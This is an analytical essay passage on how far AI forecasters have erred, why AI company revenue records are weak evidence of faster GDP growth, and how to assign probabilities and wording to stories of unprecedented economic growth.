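If forecasters have been wrong about AI in a consistent direction, their current probabilities may need adjusting. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months took between six and eighteen months.

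Forecasts about mathematics had the largest errors. Todd's own forecast, higher than most, was that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

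Revenue also came in above most forecasts, but GDP did not. Todd and most forecasters had expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. An older Open Philanthropy analysis of a Metaculus forecasting tournament similarly found that forecasters had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but somewhat overestimated economic indicators.

Todd's "almost everyone" may be too strong for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes only one exception where the median forecast was far too low, the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, which it underestimated by 20 percentage points. Todd also chose which forecasts to score, and 18 months is a short period in which errors on related tests are likely to be correlated.

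These results are a good reason to raise the probability of rapid AI progress above the economists' 14%. They are much weaker evidence about whether rapid progress would bring rapid growth. GDP has barely responded so far, but both sides expected that at this stage. The calculation above, which uses the economists' own figures, shows that most of their doubt about growth would remain even if they corrected their view of AI.

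### Why a company record is weak evidence about GDP

Anthropic has already broken the record for one year's revenue growth at its size, but that doesn't mean national records for economic growth should fall next, because a company can grow by taking sales from others. If customers move $50 billion of spending from older software to AI, the AI company sets a record while total spending stays the same. A country can do something similar by exporting more, but the world as a whole cannot.

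There are also far more companies than large economies. Among thousands of companies, at least one is nearly always growing extraordinarily fast, and the record comes from the most extreme case. A large economy's growth is an average over all its companies, including those that lose sales to the fastest growers.

Companies have set growth records in the past without countries doing the same. ByteDance, Tesla and Nvidia all grew at extraordinary rates while the world economy grew at its usual pace. An AI company might have a 90% chance of setting a record if much faster economic growth is coming and a 50% chance if it is not. By Bayes' rule, such a record would then raise a 1% starting probability of much faster economic growth to only 1.8%.

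Hanson makes the same point about any fast-growing process. Such processes almost always slow down once the size of the economy limits them, and they very rarely change the economy so much that total growth speeds up to match them. Christiano roughly estimates that an automated sector that doubles every year or two would add about 5 percentage points to annual growth once it made up 10% of the economy. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was about 0.1% of world output in October 2026, and their value added was smaller. Even if that revenue tripled every year, it would take about four years to reach 10%.

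### Stories that need several records

A story that requires several records to be broken is never more probable than the least likely of them, and is usually less probable. For example, if record company revenue, factory construction and GDP growth each have a 10% chance, the chance of all three is 0.1% if they are independent and 10% if they always occur together.

Most AI stories fall somewhere in between, because the records in them share a cause. AI that could do any job would make all three more likely. But one record may also make another harder to achieve, since a rush to build data centres takes electricians and power stations that new factories need.

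It is therefore better to multiply conditional probabilities than separate ones. A reader of *AI 2027* might think superhuman AI has a 10% chance of arriving by the story's date. If it does arrive, the number of factories might have a 20% chance of doubling every year, and if that happens, world output might have a 50% chance of doubling too. Multiplying these gives the story's robot economy a 1% chance. The numbers are only illustrative, but writing them down shows which step the reader doubts most.

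If one unprecedented event requires another, readers should not count the second as a further reason to doubt the story. Growth of 100% a year, for example, almost certainly requires record investment, so a low probability for the growth already accounts for the difficulty of the investment. But if a story needs both unprecedented AI-driven growth in Europe and a separate, unprecedented political treaty, either could easily fail on its own, so both count against the story.

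### Wording the verdict

If a story implies a range of growth rates with its low end within the record and its high end beyond it, the story is too vague for a verdict. In other cases, one of these wordings should fit:

| Verdict | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Within the record | A similar economy or company has grown as fast for as long | Goldman Sachs: US growth of 3.5% a year for ten years |
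| Within the record only for a different kind of case | The precedents differ in a way that matters | Musk: the US economy doubles in six years, as only tiny Singapore's did among the catch-up economies |
| Beyond the record, with a mechanism already at work | The cause is visible today, though perhaps not on the scale required | The leading AI company sells $140 billion in 2027, up from about $53 billion in 2026, as businesses buy more agents |
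| Beyond the record, with an assumed mechanism | The story gives a cause that nobody has yet observed | *AI 2027*: self-sufficient robot factories double in about a year |
| Beyond the record, with no mechanism given | The story gives only the growth rate | A story in which AI revenue triples every year until 2032, with no account of wages or total output |

The third example exceeds the record because revenue would have to grow 2.6-fold from over $50 billion. Nvidia, the closest precedent, grew 2.1-fold from $61 billion.

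The word "impossible" applies only to a story that breaks a limit its own events do not remove. Any claim that growth is "unprecedented" should always state the comparison class, the size, the length of time and the ratio to the record, because growth that is unprecedented for the United States may be ordinary for an oil-producing country.

A reader who wants to add a probability should give one for the mechanism and another for the growth that would follow. A full verdict on GATE, for example, might read: "At 30% growth a year, world output would double in 2.6 years, while the shortest doubling time on record is roughly 14 years. In the model, this growth comes from AI workers and from investment in AI of about a fifth of world output, far more than current spending. I put the chance of such AI by 2035 at 40% and, if it arrives, the chance of such growth at 5%."
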